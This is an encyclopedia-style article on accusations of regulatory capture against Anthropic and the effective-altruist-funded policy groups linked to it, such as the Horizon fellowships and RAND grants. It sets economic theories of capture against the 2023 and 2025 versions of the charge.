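# Accusations of regulatory capture against Anthropic and the policy and testing groups funded by effective altruists

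## The organisations, the money and the meaning of regulatory capture

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence (AI) company known mainly for its Claude models. Since 2023 a number of journalists, officials and investors have accused it of regulatory capture, which in everyday use means that a company has gained control of the rules meant to restrain it. The accusation extends to groups that advise governments on AI and groups that test AI models for dangerous abilities. A few wealthy donors, several of them linked to a movement called effective altruism, bought early stakes in Anthropic, and they or people close to them also fund these groups. Critics conclude from this that the groups' concern for public safety serves a private company. The best known of these critics is David Sacks, a technology investor who advised the White House on AI until March 2026. Anthropic and the groups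 deny the charge.

Most of the facts about who funds, employs or married whom are public and undisputed. People disagree about what those facts prove, and the answer depends on what scholars mean by "regulatory capture".

### Who is who

The siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, now chief executive and president, founded Anthropic in 2021 with several colleagues from OpenAI. Anthropic is one of the "frontier developers", the few firms that train the most capable models and are the main subject of laws on AI testing. An unusual feature of the company is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose part of its board.

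Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. Many of its donors treat preventing a catastrophe caused by AI as a priority, alongside older causes such as malaria and factory farming. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, are among the largest of those donors. In 2011 they started a foundation, Good Ventures, to give away most of their money. Coefficient Giving, a separate organisation, helps direct that money. Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, and most older documents in the dispute use that name. By June 2025 it had directed more than $4 billion in grants, and AI is one of the thirteen areas it works in.

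Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, has paid for research on the dangers of AI for more than a decade. He gives separately from Moskovitz and Tuna.

Three recipients of this kind of money come up repeatedly. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. It began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center, which is a Coefficient Giving grantee. Critics have recently turned to its staff's personal ties with Anthropic. The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays the salaries of technology advisers, called Horizon fellows, who work temporarily in government offices and think tanks. RAND is a much older research institute that does much of its work for the US government. Horizon and RAND have both received Coefficient Giving grants.

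On 28 May 2021 Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million in its first funding round, led by Tallinn, though some commentators wrongly say Moskovitz led it. Moskovitz did take part, as did the investor James McClave, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and a grant-maker called the Center for Emerging Risk Research. The announcement does not break the total down by investor. Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a prominent effective altruist, led the second round in 2022. Anthropic again named Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research as investors, but not Moskovitz. The reference page on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, gives the size of the second round as $580 million.

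| Person or body | Tie to Anthropic | Tie to the donors or the groups they fund |
|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | Led the 2021 round, invested again in 2022 | Funds AI safety organisations |
| Dustin Moskovitz | Invested in the 2021 round | With Cari Tuna, the main source of Coefficient Giving's money |
| Sam Bankman-Fried | Led the 2022 round | Gave to effective altruist causes until FTX collapsed late in 2022 |
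| Holden Karnofsky | Married Daniela Amodei in 2017; on Anthropic's staff since January 2025 | Co-founded Open Philanthropy and helped to run it until 2023 |
| Luke Muehlhauser | Sat on Anthropic's board until 2024 | Made grants on AI policy at Open Philanthropy |
| Jason Matheny | Trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust until December 2023 | Headed RAND at the time |
| Paul Christiano | Trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust until April 2024 | Founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began |

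The network is older than Anthropic, though some of its closest links are recent. Karnofsky, who also once shared a house with Dario Amodei, married into the Amodei family nearly four years before the company existed. He sat on the board of OpenAI, now Anthropic's chief competitor, from 2017 to 2021. The trustees and the board member had all left their seats by the middle of 2024, and Karnofsky later joined Anthropic, where he works on its safety policies.

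### Theories of capture

The modern idea of regulatory capture goes back to the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly serves its benefit. He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" there, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, but it has become associated with him. Stigler started from the state's power to compel, which no private firm has. He argued that a politically influential industry will try to use that power, and listed four things it might want: cash subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, help against substitute products, and fixed prices.

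Control of entry is the regulatory benefit that matters for AI, and Stigler explained why firms often prefer it to money. The United States at the time limited oil imports by quota, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. He reckoned the oil industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. But cash draws newcomers, who take a share of it, whereas a quota can keep the benefit among existing firms. Critics of AI testing rules argue similarly that a large company can absorb the cost of audits and safety reports, while a start-up may not be able to.

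Stigler thought that small firms tend to have more influence in politics than in the market, so the largest firm does not always win. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners got import rights equal to 11.4 per cent of the oil they processed each day, and the largest got 3.8 per cent. Later economists have also qualified his central claim. A retrospective in ProMarket, a journal on business and politics, lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes a more moderate version from the economist Sam Peltzman, in which a rule may do real good for health or safety and still help big firms against small ones. His example is American drug approval, where the tests required for a new medicine cost a great deal and established companies can bear that cost far more easily than small innovators. If AI testing works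 the same way, proof that it hurts start-ups would not show that the public is worse off.

Bruce Yandle, an economist who was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission when he wrote on the subject, added campaigners to the account of regulatory capture. His *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) observes that people often want the protection of regulation rather than relief from it. Industry and labour, he wrote, want "protection from competition, from technological change, and from losses that threaten profits and jobs" (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2025). The title refers to laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Lee's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* explains that Baptists backed these laws because they thought Sunday drinking was wrong, and bootleggers backed them because closed shops left the day's trade to illegal moonshine. The bootleggers' interest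 alone might never have got a law passed, but the Baptists gave politicians a reason they could repeat in public.

Critics in the dispute over AI cast safety campaigners as the Baptists and Anthropic as the bootlegger. The comparison is useful, but it proves less than people who use it tend to assume. Bootleggers and Baptists want the same law for their own reasons and need never meet, so one would expect a nonprofit and a company to support the same bill whether or not either has any influence over the other. The comparison also leaves out people who belong to both groups, such as a founder who fears AI and owns shares in an AI company, or a donor who gives to safety research and invests in the company that promises to be careful. Yandle, who proposed the theory, called it "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999).

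Neither Stigler nor Yandle had much to say about friendship. The legal scholar James Kwak took that up after the financial crisis of 2008. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, opens with a Californian, Barbara Smiley, who sued Citibank in 1992 over late fees on credit cards. While the case was running, the federal agency that supervised Citibank proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest, which meant that only the law of South Dakota, the lenient state where the bank had put its card business, would apply. The Supreme Court deferred to the agency and Citibank won. Kwak does not allege bribery. He thinks regulators often come to see the world as the firms do, through three channels:

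- identity, because people trust those they count as members of their own group;
- status, because people defer to the rich, the clever and the prestigious;
- relationships, because people listen to those in their own social circle.

He supports this with laboratory and field experiments. In one, trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than they trusted others, even though the army had assigned them to platoons at random. He also counts 148 former employees of financial regulators who registered as lobbyists between 2009 and the middle of 2010, and suggests that regulators and lobbyists were often the same people at different stages of their careers.

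Shared movements, shared houses and marriages are the kind of tie Kwak had in mind, so cultural capture is the version of the theory that best fits the Anthropic network. It is also the hardest to establish, and Kwak accepts that one can seldom prove it decided a regulator's choice. He wrote in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013) that the hard part of writing the chapter was telling cultural capture from "plain old ideology", and he conceded in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016) that regulators' decisions always have more causes than are needed to explain them. *Cultural capture among regulators* (2025), a systematic review of 39 studies, proposes 33 behavioural signs that may eventually help researchers detect it. The theory is also harder to apply to Anthropic because Kwak's cases involved officials who picked up the outlook of an existing industry. Many of the people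 in the Anthropic network worried about AI before the company existed, and it may have got its outlook from them.

### What counts as proof

The most demanding answer comes from two Harvard scholars. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that writers on the subject move too quickly from a plausible story to a verdict. On their definition, capture occurs when regulation moves consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards that of the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". A person who alleges it ought to show three things:

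1. a "defeasible" account of the public interest, meaning one stated clearly enough that somebody could show it to be wrong;
2. a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. action and intent by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Neither motive nor the fact that the industry gained can substitute for the third item, since firms can gain by accident, through an official's mistake, or as a by-product of a rule that serves everyone. Carpenter and Moss disagree here with Stigler, who thought that one should work out the purpose of a law from its effects. They quote the economist Roger Noll's objection that every rule moves money from someone to someone else, so anyone who looks for a winner will find one. They add, in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2014), that a correlation between what an industry wants and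 what an agency does may only mean that the two interests coincide.

In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the federal railroad commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision and would lean towards the railroads as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss observe that it shows only what one interested party predicted. Whether the commission went on to behave that way needs separate evidence.

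In their scheme, capture is a matter of degree. Under "weak" capture, a special interest reduces the benefit of a rule, but the public is still better off than it would be with no rule. Under "strong" capture, the public would be better off if the rule were scrapped or replaced entirely. They also describe "corrosive" capture, in which firms get rules weakened or removed, and they mention federal preemption of state law as one favoured tool. The same test therefore applies to AI companies that lobby against testing rules. They also allow that an interest outside the regulated industry, such as a union or a group of activists, can capture a regulator. A critic could therefore accuse the donors alone, without Anthropic, but that would be a different charge and would need different evidence.

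Their standard is high, perhaps too high. They admit that it may miss real cases, but defend it by arguing that false alarms are currently much more common. The first item is also difficult, because people disagree about what the public interest is. Carpenter, in ProMarket, suggests defining it by the statutes Congress has passed. That helps less with advanced AI, where much of the dispute is about what the statutes should contain.

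### The Civil Aeronautics Board

The American case that comes closest to meeting the standard is airline regulation. From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled fares and decided which airlines could fly which routes between states. By 1971, Stigler reported, it had not let a single new trunk airline start up. Critics argued that travellers paid for this. Their argument supplies the first two items on the list, a testable account of the public interest and a policy that ran against it. At a Senate hearing in 1975 Donald Baker, a senior antitrust official at the Justice Department, blamed the board's wide discretion and the way the board used it. He told the senators that regulators with that kind of freedom generally came under the heavy influence of the people they regulated. Congress removed the controls a few years later and eventually closed the board. Yandle noted in 1983 that a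 number of airline executives longed for the certainty of regulated prices.

Carpenter and Moss still do not call the case proven. On the last item, whether the airlines' own deliberate action produced the policy, they write that the proof "remains elusive". Capture will probably be harder to prove for AI, because the airline case involved more than three decades of consistent decisions and a single agency, while the AI rules in dispute are a few years old at most and come from several governments.

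Applying the standard to Anthropic means answering four questions. The first comes from the accusers and the other three from Carpenter and Moss.

1. Do the testers, policy groups or officials depend on Anthropic or its investors? Dependence is a way in which capture might happen, and no proof that it did. The size of the sums matters, and so does what a group would lose by crossing the company. For a tester there is a more direct check, which is whether it treats Anthropic's models more gently than those of rival firms.
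2. Did these people influence the rules? A fellow in a Senate office has an opportunity. Influence means that some provision would have read differently, or would not have existed, without that person.
3. Do the rules favour Anthropic over the public? As with drug approval, a rule can burden small firms and still be worth having. It also matters whether large AI companies with no link to the donors would gain just as much.
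4. Did Anthropic intend it? Carpenter and Moss require that an industry "actively and knowingly" push regulation away from the public interest. A company that backed a bad rule in the honest belief that it was a good one would fall outside their definition, which is one reason why so much of the dispute turns on whether Anthropic's leaders mean what they say about the dangers of AI.

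## The 2023 charge: a donor network inside Washington

The reporter Brendan Bordelon made the first full version of the accusation in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, which Politico published on 13 October 2023. He reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy had in effect created the year before. Open Philanthropy had also given tens of millions of dollars to the think tanks that policymakers consult on AI. Critics in the article feared that Congress would neglect the harms AI was already doing, and that any rules it wrote would protect the leading AI companies.

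In 2023 those companies were OpenAI and Anthropic, and the article treated them as a pair. Anthropic's ties were the investment, the board seat, the trusteeship and the marriage. OpenAI had similar ties. In 2016 its chief executive, Sam Altman, led a $50 million investment in Asana, a software company that Moskovitz had founded and was then running. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive, sat on the boards of both OpenAI and Asana. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied that the 2017 grant paid for safety work and bought no shares. OpenAI was the larger company, and Altman had already asked Congress for licensing, so a reader at the time could reasonably have thought the story was about OpenAI.

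### The Horizon fellows

Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first group of Horizon fellows. Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist who had once spent a few months as a contractor at OpenAI, ran the project and became Horizon's executive director. He described the program in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows took about ten weeks of part-time training in policymaking, then talked to possible hosts. Horizon paid those who matched with a host to work there full time for a year or two. Most received a base salary of $105,000, and recent graduates received $70,000. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay people who work in federal offices.

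The story mattered because of where Horizon fellows worked. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had three main lieutenants on AI legislation: Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or on biosecurity, the prevention of engineered and natural pandemics. Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed with Josh Hawley that companies should need a licence to work on advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other current or former fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and on the House Science and Senate Commerce committees. Photographs showed at least two fellows at a closed Senate forum on AI that September.

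Politico wrote that the fellows appeared to be directly involved in writing AI bills, and pointed to an Open Philanthropy web page that listed "drafting legislation" among their likely tasks. The article named no provision that a fellow had written. Heinrich's office said that his fellow always worked under senior staff, and Young's office said that his fellow had little to do with AI. The Commerce Committee said that its fellow had worked mostly on matters arising from the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law on semiconductors and research. In the most important case, Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan. Rounds's office did not reply.

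Zwetsloot said that Horizon did not screen applicants for fear of an AI catastrophe, that its fellows held a wide range of views on the subject, and that it did not steer them to particular congressional offices. Levine said that Open Philanthropy had played no active part in screening, training or placing anyone. But Politico found an Open Philanthropy document, last updated in August 2022, which said the programme was open to, among others, people who shared its funder's interest in "global catastrophic risks" and the long-term effects of technology. The same document valued "ideological diversity" and asked for no particular worldview. By October 2023 Horizon's own page about the fellowship no longer included the sentence about shared interests, and none of the published replies explained why. Being open to such people falls well short of testing applicants' beliefs, but an applicant who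 read the sentence would have known what the funder cared about.

Where a programme advertises may matter more than how it screens applicants. The recruitment post *Want to work on US emerging tech policy?* asked for a demonstrated interest in emerging technology and did not ask about views on risk, but it appeared on LessWrong, a discussion site where many people worry about AI. The effective altruism movement's jobs board listed *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under "Global catastrophic risks". Horizon also recruits through university careers offices, so the pool is wider than the movement. A person close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner, for *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, that some fellows doubted the movement's ideas, and some had published essays against its more apocalyptic arguments. Without a survey of the fellows,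 both the suspicion and the defence rest on anecdote.

### Grants to RAND, CSET and CNAS

A small part of the money went to the fellowship. Much more went to research institutes, including the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank that works on defence.

| Recipient | Open Philanthropy money reported in 2023 | Purpose |
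|---|---|---|
| CSET | $55 million before its launch in 2019, $42 million in 2021 | Launch of the centre, then further support |
| RAND | $5.5 million in April 2023, $10 million in May 2023 | Risks from advanced AI; biosecurity |
| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million in late 2022 | A grant to the group that organised a public letter on extinction from AI in May 2023 |
| Horizon | Nearly $3 million in 2022 | The first fellows |
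| CNAS | Several grants, total not given | Dangers of advanced AI, with one grant in 2020 for the researcher Paul Scharre |

The largest grant, to CSET, came two years before Anthropic existed, so the donors cannot have made it for Anthropic's benefit. The grant to Scharre, who later argued for licensing, also predates the company. The 2023 grants could still have been meant to benefit the company, but the earlier ones suggest that the donors settled on AI as a policy cause before they had a stake in Anthropic.

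Jason Matheny is connected to most of the entries in the table. He was CSET's founding director, worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, and then became head of RAND, where he could spend both of the 2023 grants as he saw fit. In September 2023 he joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. He had also recommended licensing to the House Science Committee and in the *Washington Post*. RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, said that the institute had reviewed the trusteeship for conflicts, and he called Matheny a "financially disinterested trustee". That is accurate, since the trustees hold no financial stake in Anthropic, but it doesn't settle whether someone who helps choose a company's directors can advise Congress impartially on that company's industry.

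The article reported that Jeff Alstott, an information scientist at RAND who had worked with Matheny in the White House, emailed several people at the Omidyar Network on 19 April 2023. The network is a set of policy groups that the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar established. Alstott attached a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI, meant to "constrain the proliferation" of the most powerful systems, and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He said it was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. Hiday confirmed the email and said Alstott wanted the plan kept private because it was unfinished. He also said RAND's rules prevent any funder from influencing its analysis.

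Critics looking for influence have something definite here, since an expert at a grantee privately circulated a specific policy to the people who write laws. The money probably did not produce the plan, because RAND received its first AI grant that same month, and by the 19th Alstott had already shown a detailed text around Congress. Open Philanthropy may well have chosen RAND because people there already shared its views. Alstott also testified publicly about AI and biological weapons to a Senate subcommittee that September, and Senator Mitt Romney said afterwards that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

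CSET acknowledged that Open Philanthropy was its largest donor but said it had complete discretion over its own research and recommendations. CNAS said it took no institutional positions and accepted money from many sources. Statements like these are standard at think tanks, and outsiders can rarely check them. Even if a think tank is fully independent, a donor could get what it wanted by choosing one that already shared its views.

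### Present harms and licences

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, criticized the network's ideas. Venkatasubramanian had co-written the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published in 2022. Raji called the concern with speculative harms "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing" and thought it would draw lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, threats to copyright and the loss of privacy. Venkatasubramanian said that Congress gives technology very little time and then moves on, so "if you only have one shot, what do you do?" If he is right, talk of extinction does damage even when it is sincere. He also called the whole subject "speculative science fiction" and questioned how likely the feared events were.

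Hiday replied that analysts can and should study catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time. CSET said that some of its researchers focus on existing harms, and Levine said that Open Philanthropy funds many people who do not particularly share its fears. These replies may all be true, but they do not address Venkatasubramanian's point, which was about how Congress spends its time. His argument is also incomplete, because to show that one concern displaced another, he would need some reason to think that Congress would otherwise have acted on bias or privacy. Congress had failed for years to pass a general privacy law before the first Horizon fellow arrived.

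The critics' other argument was that only a subset of companies could cope with a licensing regime, which Raji said "concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further". This is Stigler's point about control of entry. The argument had some force in 2023 because a leading company was asking for licensing. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress wants to regulate AI. Big Tech is eager to help* (2023) reported Altman's testimony that AI firms should meet safety requirements, possibly through government licensing or registration. In the same article, Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, advised lawmakers to ask how any company's proposal would affect its profits.

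Under the attention argument, the companies gain because Congress never writes the rules that would constrain them now, while under the licensing argument they gain because Congress writes rules that small rivals cannot meet. Both could happen at once if a law licensed the most advanced models and ignored discrimination. But evidence for one argument is not evidence for the other, and the article moved between them without much warning.

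Levine denied that the big companies would gain from licensing. He wrote that rules aimed at the most advanced models would put special costs on firms with vast resources, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and help start-ups and independent researchers, whose less dangerous systems would be exempt. Venkatasubramanian answered that any limit on who may do "risky" work would put today's leaders in the best position. Which of them is right depends largely on which models a law covers.

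On what was public in 2023, the licensing charge fitted OpenAI much better than Anthropic. In June of that year Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark tweeted that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". Matheny, Alstott and Scharre, who all worked at institutes with Open Philanthropy money, favoured it. If the donors' network had been working on Anthropic's behalf, one would expect the network and the company to agree on the policy that critics called a gift to the company. But a tweet from one founder is thin evidence, and a company can publicly oppose a rule that it would quietly welcome. Anthropic's spokespeople declined to comment on the record, so nobody confirmed that Clark spoke for the firm.

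### Conflicts of interest and disclosure

Tim Stretton directed work on congressional oversight at the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. He thought that fellows should stay away from any issue on which their funder has a specific policy interest, and that they should not draft laws or brief members of Congress on matters from which their backers might profit. Because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, he thought Horizon's fellows broke this rule. He said that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" and called it a conflict of interest. Neither Stretton nor David Skaggs objected to the network's ideas about AI.

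Stretton's position contains two standards, one about financial interests and a stricter one about policy interests, and the replies met only the first. Levine said that the idea that Open Philanthropy, its funders or its grantees were "motivated by pecuniary interests is misguided", and that Luke Muehlhauser, its grant-maker on Anthropic's board, had no financial interest in the company. Moskovitz promised that any gains from his Anthropic shares would go "entirely" back into his philanthropy, and said he had invested for the same reason he gave, to make AI safer. Even if all of this is true, Open Philanthropy still had a strong policy interest in AI, which it never hid. By Stretton's stricter standard, that interest alone meant its fellows should not have worked on AI legislation.

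The pledge means Moskovitz would not get richer himself if Anthropic did well, but his philanthropy would have more to spend, including on AI policy. None of Levine's published answers dealt with Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy, whose wife was Anthropic's president.

Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". He thought that using Horizon as an intermediary looked like an attempt to mask the ties, and compared it to a pro-Israel lobby that paid for foreign policy staff through a foundation ostensibly at arm's length. Venkatasubramanian also said, "It's all kind of hidden." Yet Horizon listed its fellows and where they worked on its website, which Politico used for part of its reporting. A senator's staff could have looked up who employed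 their fellow, though the source of Horizon's own money was harder to find.

Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on fellows since the first $3 million, saying the figure was "in flux". Zwetsloot said that Horizon now operated independently but did not answer when asked what share of its budget still came from Open Philanthropy. That November, he told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Open Philanthropy's launch grants were a "runway", that Horizon now had to raise money widely, and that it turned down donors who wanted to influence specific policies.

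Tax filings have since given a partial answer. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page on a database of grants, lists $30.1 million to the institute from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the Moskovitz and Tuna foundation, gave $11.8 million of it, or about 39 per cent, in a single grant in 2023. The National Philanthropic Trust gave $7.5 million and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation gave $6.5 million. Both manage funds for individual donors, whose names need not appear in the filings. Moskovitz and Tuna were therefore the largest known source by a wide margin, but almost half of the recorded money came through bodies that can hide the original giver, so Skaggs's complaint about disclosure has held up better than most of the others.

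### Fellows paid for by technology companies

When Politico asked about conflicts, Levine and Zwetsloot had both mentioned other groups that fund technology fellows in Congress, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a scientific society. Seven weeks later, on 3 December, Bordelon (2023) reported in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had supplied about 35 per cent of the money for a new AAAS programme. The programme had placed six AI fellows in the Senate in October, two of them with Heinrich and Rounds, who already had Horizon fellows.

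The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who still advised Microsoft's chief executive and also OpenAI. He pitched it to the head of the AAAS over dinner in July, then wrote to friends, many of whom ran the companies involved. The AAAS said the companies had no say in who became a fellow or where the fellows worked, and Mundie said he had acted on his own initiative. Horizon gave $150,000 from what Zwetsloot called "leftover general funds". Stretton raised the same objection as before and asked how people would feel if Bank of America or Chase paid for staff on the Banking Committee.

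This second article weakens the idea that Open Philanthropy had done something unusual. The AAAS alone placed more than 270 scientists and engineers across Congress and federal agencies that year, though it paid for nearly all of them without company money. In 1995 Congress had closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on technical questions, and outsiders had been filling that role. The five companies, which did not include Anthropic, also had a more direct commercial interest in AI law than any foundation did.

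TechCongress, the other precedent that Levine and Zwetsloot cited, began with money from Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, but had stopped taking company money by 2023. Its founder, Travis Moore, told Bordelon that he looked for people with a general interest in technology policy and that an applicant who wanted to work only on AI was "a red flag". Horizon, by contrast, recruited specialists in AI and biotechnology, the two subjects that its main funder cared about most. Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, worried that Congress never builds up knowledge of its own because fellows tend to leave after a year or two.

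### Reactions to the article

Other outlets mostly repeated the October story in stronger terms. In *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, Lazzaro (2023) told *Fortune* readers that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence", but noted for comparison that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft had spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. Conservative publications portrayed the network differently. Raji and Venkatasubramanian had complained that it ignored discrimination and privacy, whereas the Daily Caller News Foundation wrote of a "left-wing billionaire-backed" organisation and The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington* repeated Stretton's criticism for a right-wing readership. People who wanted more regulation of AI and people who wanted less could therefore use the same facts.

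Many effective altruists thought the coverage unfair. They complained that the article set a lower standard for the accusations than for the defence, and that it made a movement with a large literature on AI risk look careless. For instance, Venkatasubramanian had asked what basis there was for the fear of catastrophe, a question effective altruists had written about at length. They were also annoyed that Levine's argument about costs was flatly contradicted without a counter-argument. That complaint is only partly fair, since Raji had given a reason earlier in the article. Others accepted more of the coverage. One thought it reasonable to raise the investments, board seats and marriage, but guessed that Horizon would look ordinary beside the usual ways companies and foundations court Congress. Another observed that effective altruists tended to write for each other, using jargon and assuming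 the reader already agreed.

The headline's claim that the network "took over Washington" soon looked dated. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, a 2024 follow-up in the same publication, described a loose campaign against strict AI rules, led by IBM and Meta and supported by Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch, among others. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman who had declared himself "freaked out" by advanced AI in 2023, now co-chaired the House task force on AI and was unconvinced that Congress needed to crack down. Fellows may have influenced particular offices, but the Blumenthal and Hawley licensing plan, the policy that most alarmed the critics in October 2023, never became law.

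### Horizon since 2023

Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, counted more than 50 Horizon placements in its assessment *Horizon Institute for Public Service* and recommended Horizon to donors. It found that every fellow who had finished had stayed in policy or public service, but it relied partly on interviews with fellows and thought it too early to judge the effect on their careers. By July 2026, Horizon had grown to over 100 fellows and alumni, and more than 90 per cent of alumni had moved into full-time jobs in policy or government, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), which reproduced Horizon's call for applicants. Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026) reported that TechCongress had placed 140 people over a longer period, and that about two-thirds of them had gone into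 public service or nonprofits.

The retention rate matters to the critics' case because a fellow who stays keeps any influence after the donor stops paying. The Senate Commerce Committee had already hired its Horizon fellow by October 2023. The new call offers fellows in the 2027 group a base salary of $130,000 and adds a senior grade, usually for people with at least 12 years' experience, that pays $190,000 or more and may involve advising senior decision-makers. A separate AI Rapid Response Fellowship places experienced people in executive branch offices as quickly as possible. Horizon has also started a virtual careers programme for people who do not want a full-time placement. La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) advertised it to students in Wisconsin.

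The Washington Examiner revived the charge in 2025. It counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and noted that the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had also taken fellows. The newspaper's concern had moved from licensing to export controls, the limits on selling advanced chips to China, which many effective altruists support. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025. The bill would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill. Horizon repeated that it takes no policy positions and that the host organisation decides what a fellow does.

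In 2023 Zwetsloot said he hoped the government would one day employ enough experts of its own to make programmes like his unnecessary. Congress has not moved far in that direction. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, published in 2026, found that congressional staff still turned to outsiders for help with AI and that critics still objected to the fellowships' links with the technology industry. By then Kosar thought privately funded fellowships were broadly good, especially if the fellows stayed in government, but he asked why Congress did not hire such people itself.

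## The 2025 charge: David Sacks and fear as a lobbying strategy

During 2023 several investors and AI scientists accused the heads of the leading AI companies of exaggerating the dangers of AI so that governments would write rules their smaller rivals could not meet. This accusation was simpler and did not involve donors, whereas Politico had traced grants and salaries. Two years later David Sacks made the same accusation against Anthropic from inside the White House.

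### Andreessen, Ng and LeCun

Marc Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) brought Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists into the argument about AI. Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, moved the story from Sunday closing laws to the national Prohibition of the 1920s. In his version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", safe from start-ups and from open-source models, which anyone can download and run. He compared this to the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 banking reform. Reformers had wanted to break up the "too big to fail" banks, but he wrote that those banks had since become much larger.

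Andreessen also addressed people who seem to belong to both groups. Anyone who takes a salary or a grant "to foster AI panic", he wrote, is probably a bootlegger, whether the money comes from a university, a think tank, an activist group or a media outlet. That test is too broad, since nearly everyone who studies a danger for a living is paid by somebody. Alan Jacobs, a critic who published a copy of the essay with hostile notes, followed one of Andreessen's links to Stanford researchers who had found many benefits in AI as well as some causes for concern. Andreessen mentioned wealthy donors only briefly, as recruits to what he called a cult, and the one he named was Sam Bankman-Fried.

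That July, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’* (Confino, 2023) reported a podcast interview in which Andreessen said that big companies wanted a market where nobody could compete without "fleets of lawyers and policy-affairs people". He thought they were lobbying against open-source models as well as start-ups. His firm would not say which companies he meant. Confino noted that Andreessen sat on the board of Meta, which supported open-source models.

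In October Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain and taught Sam Altman at Stanford, made a similar argument to the Australian Financial Review. LinuxInsider's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI* quotes him as saying that large companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" and so were creating a fear of human extinction. He said lobbyists had used that fear as a weapon.

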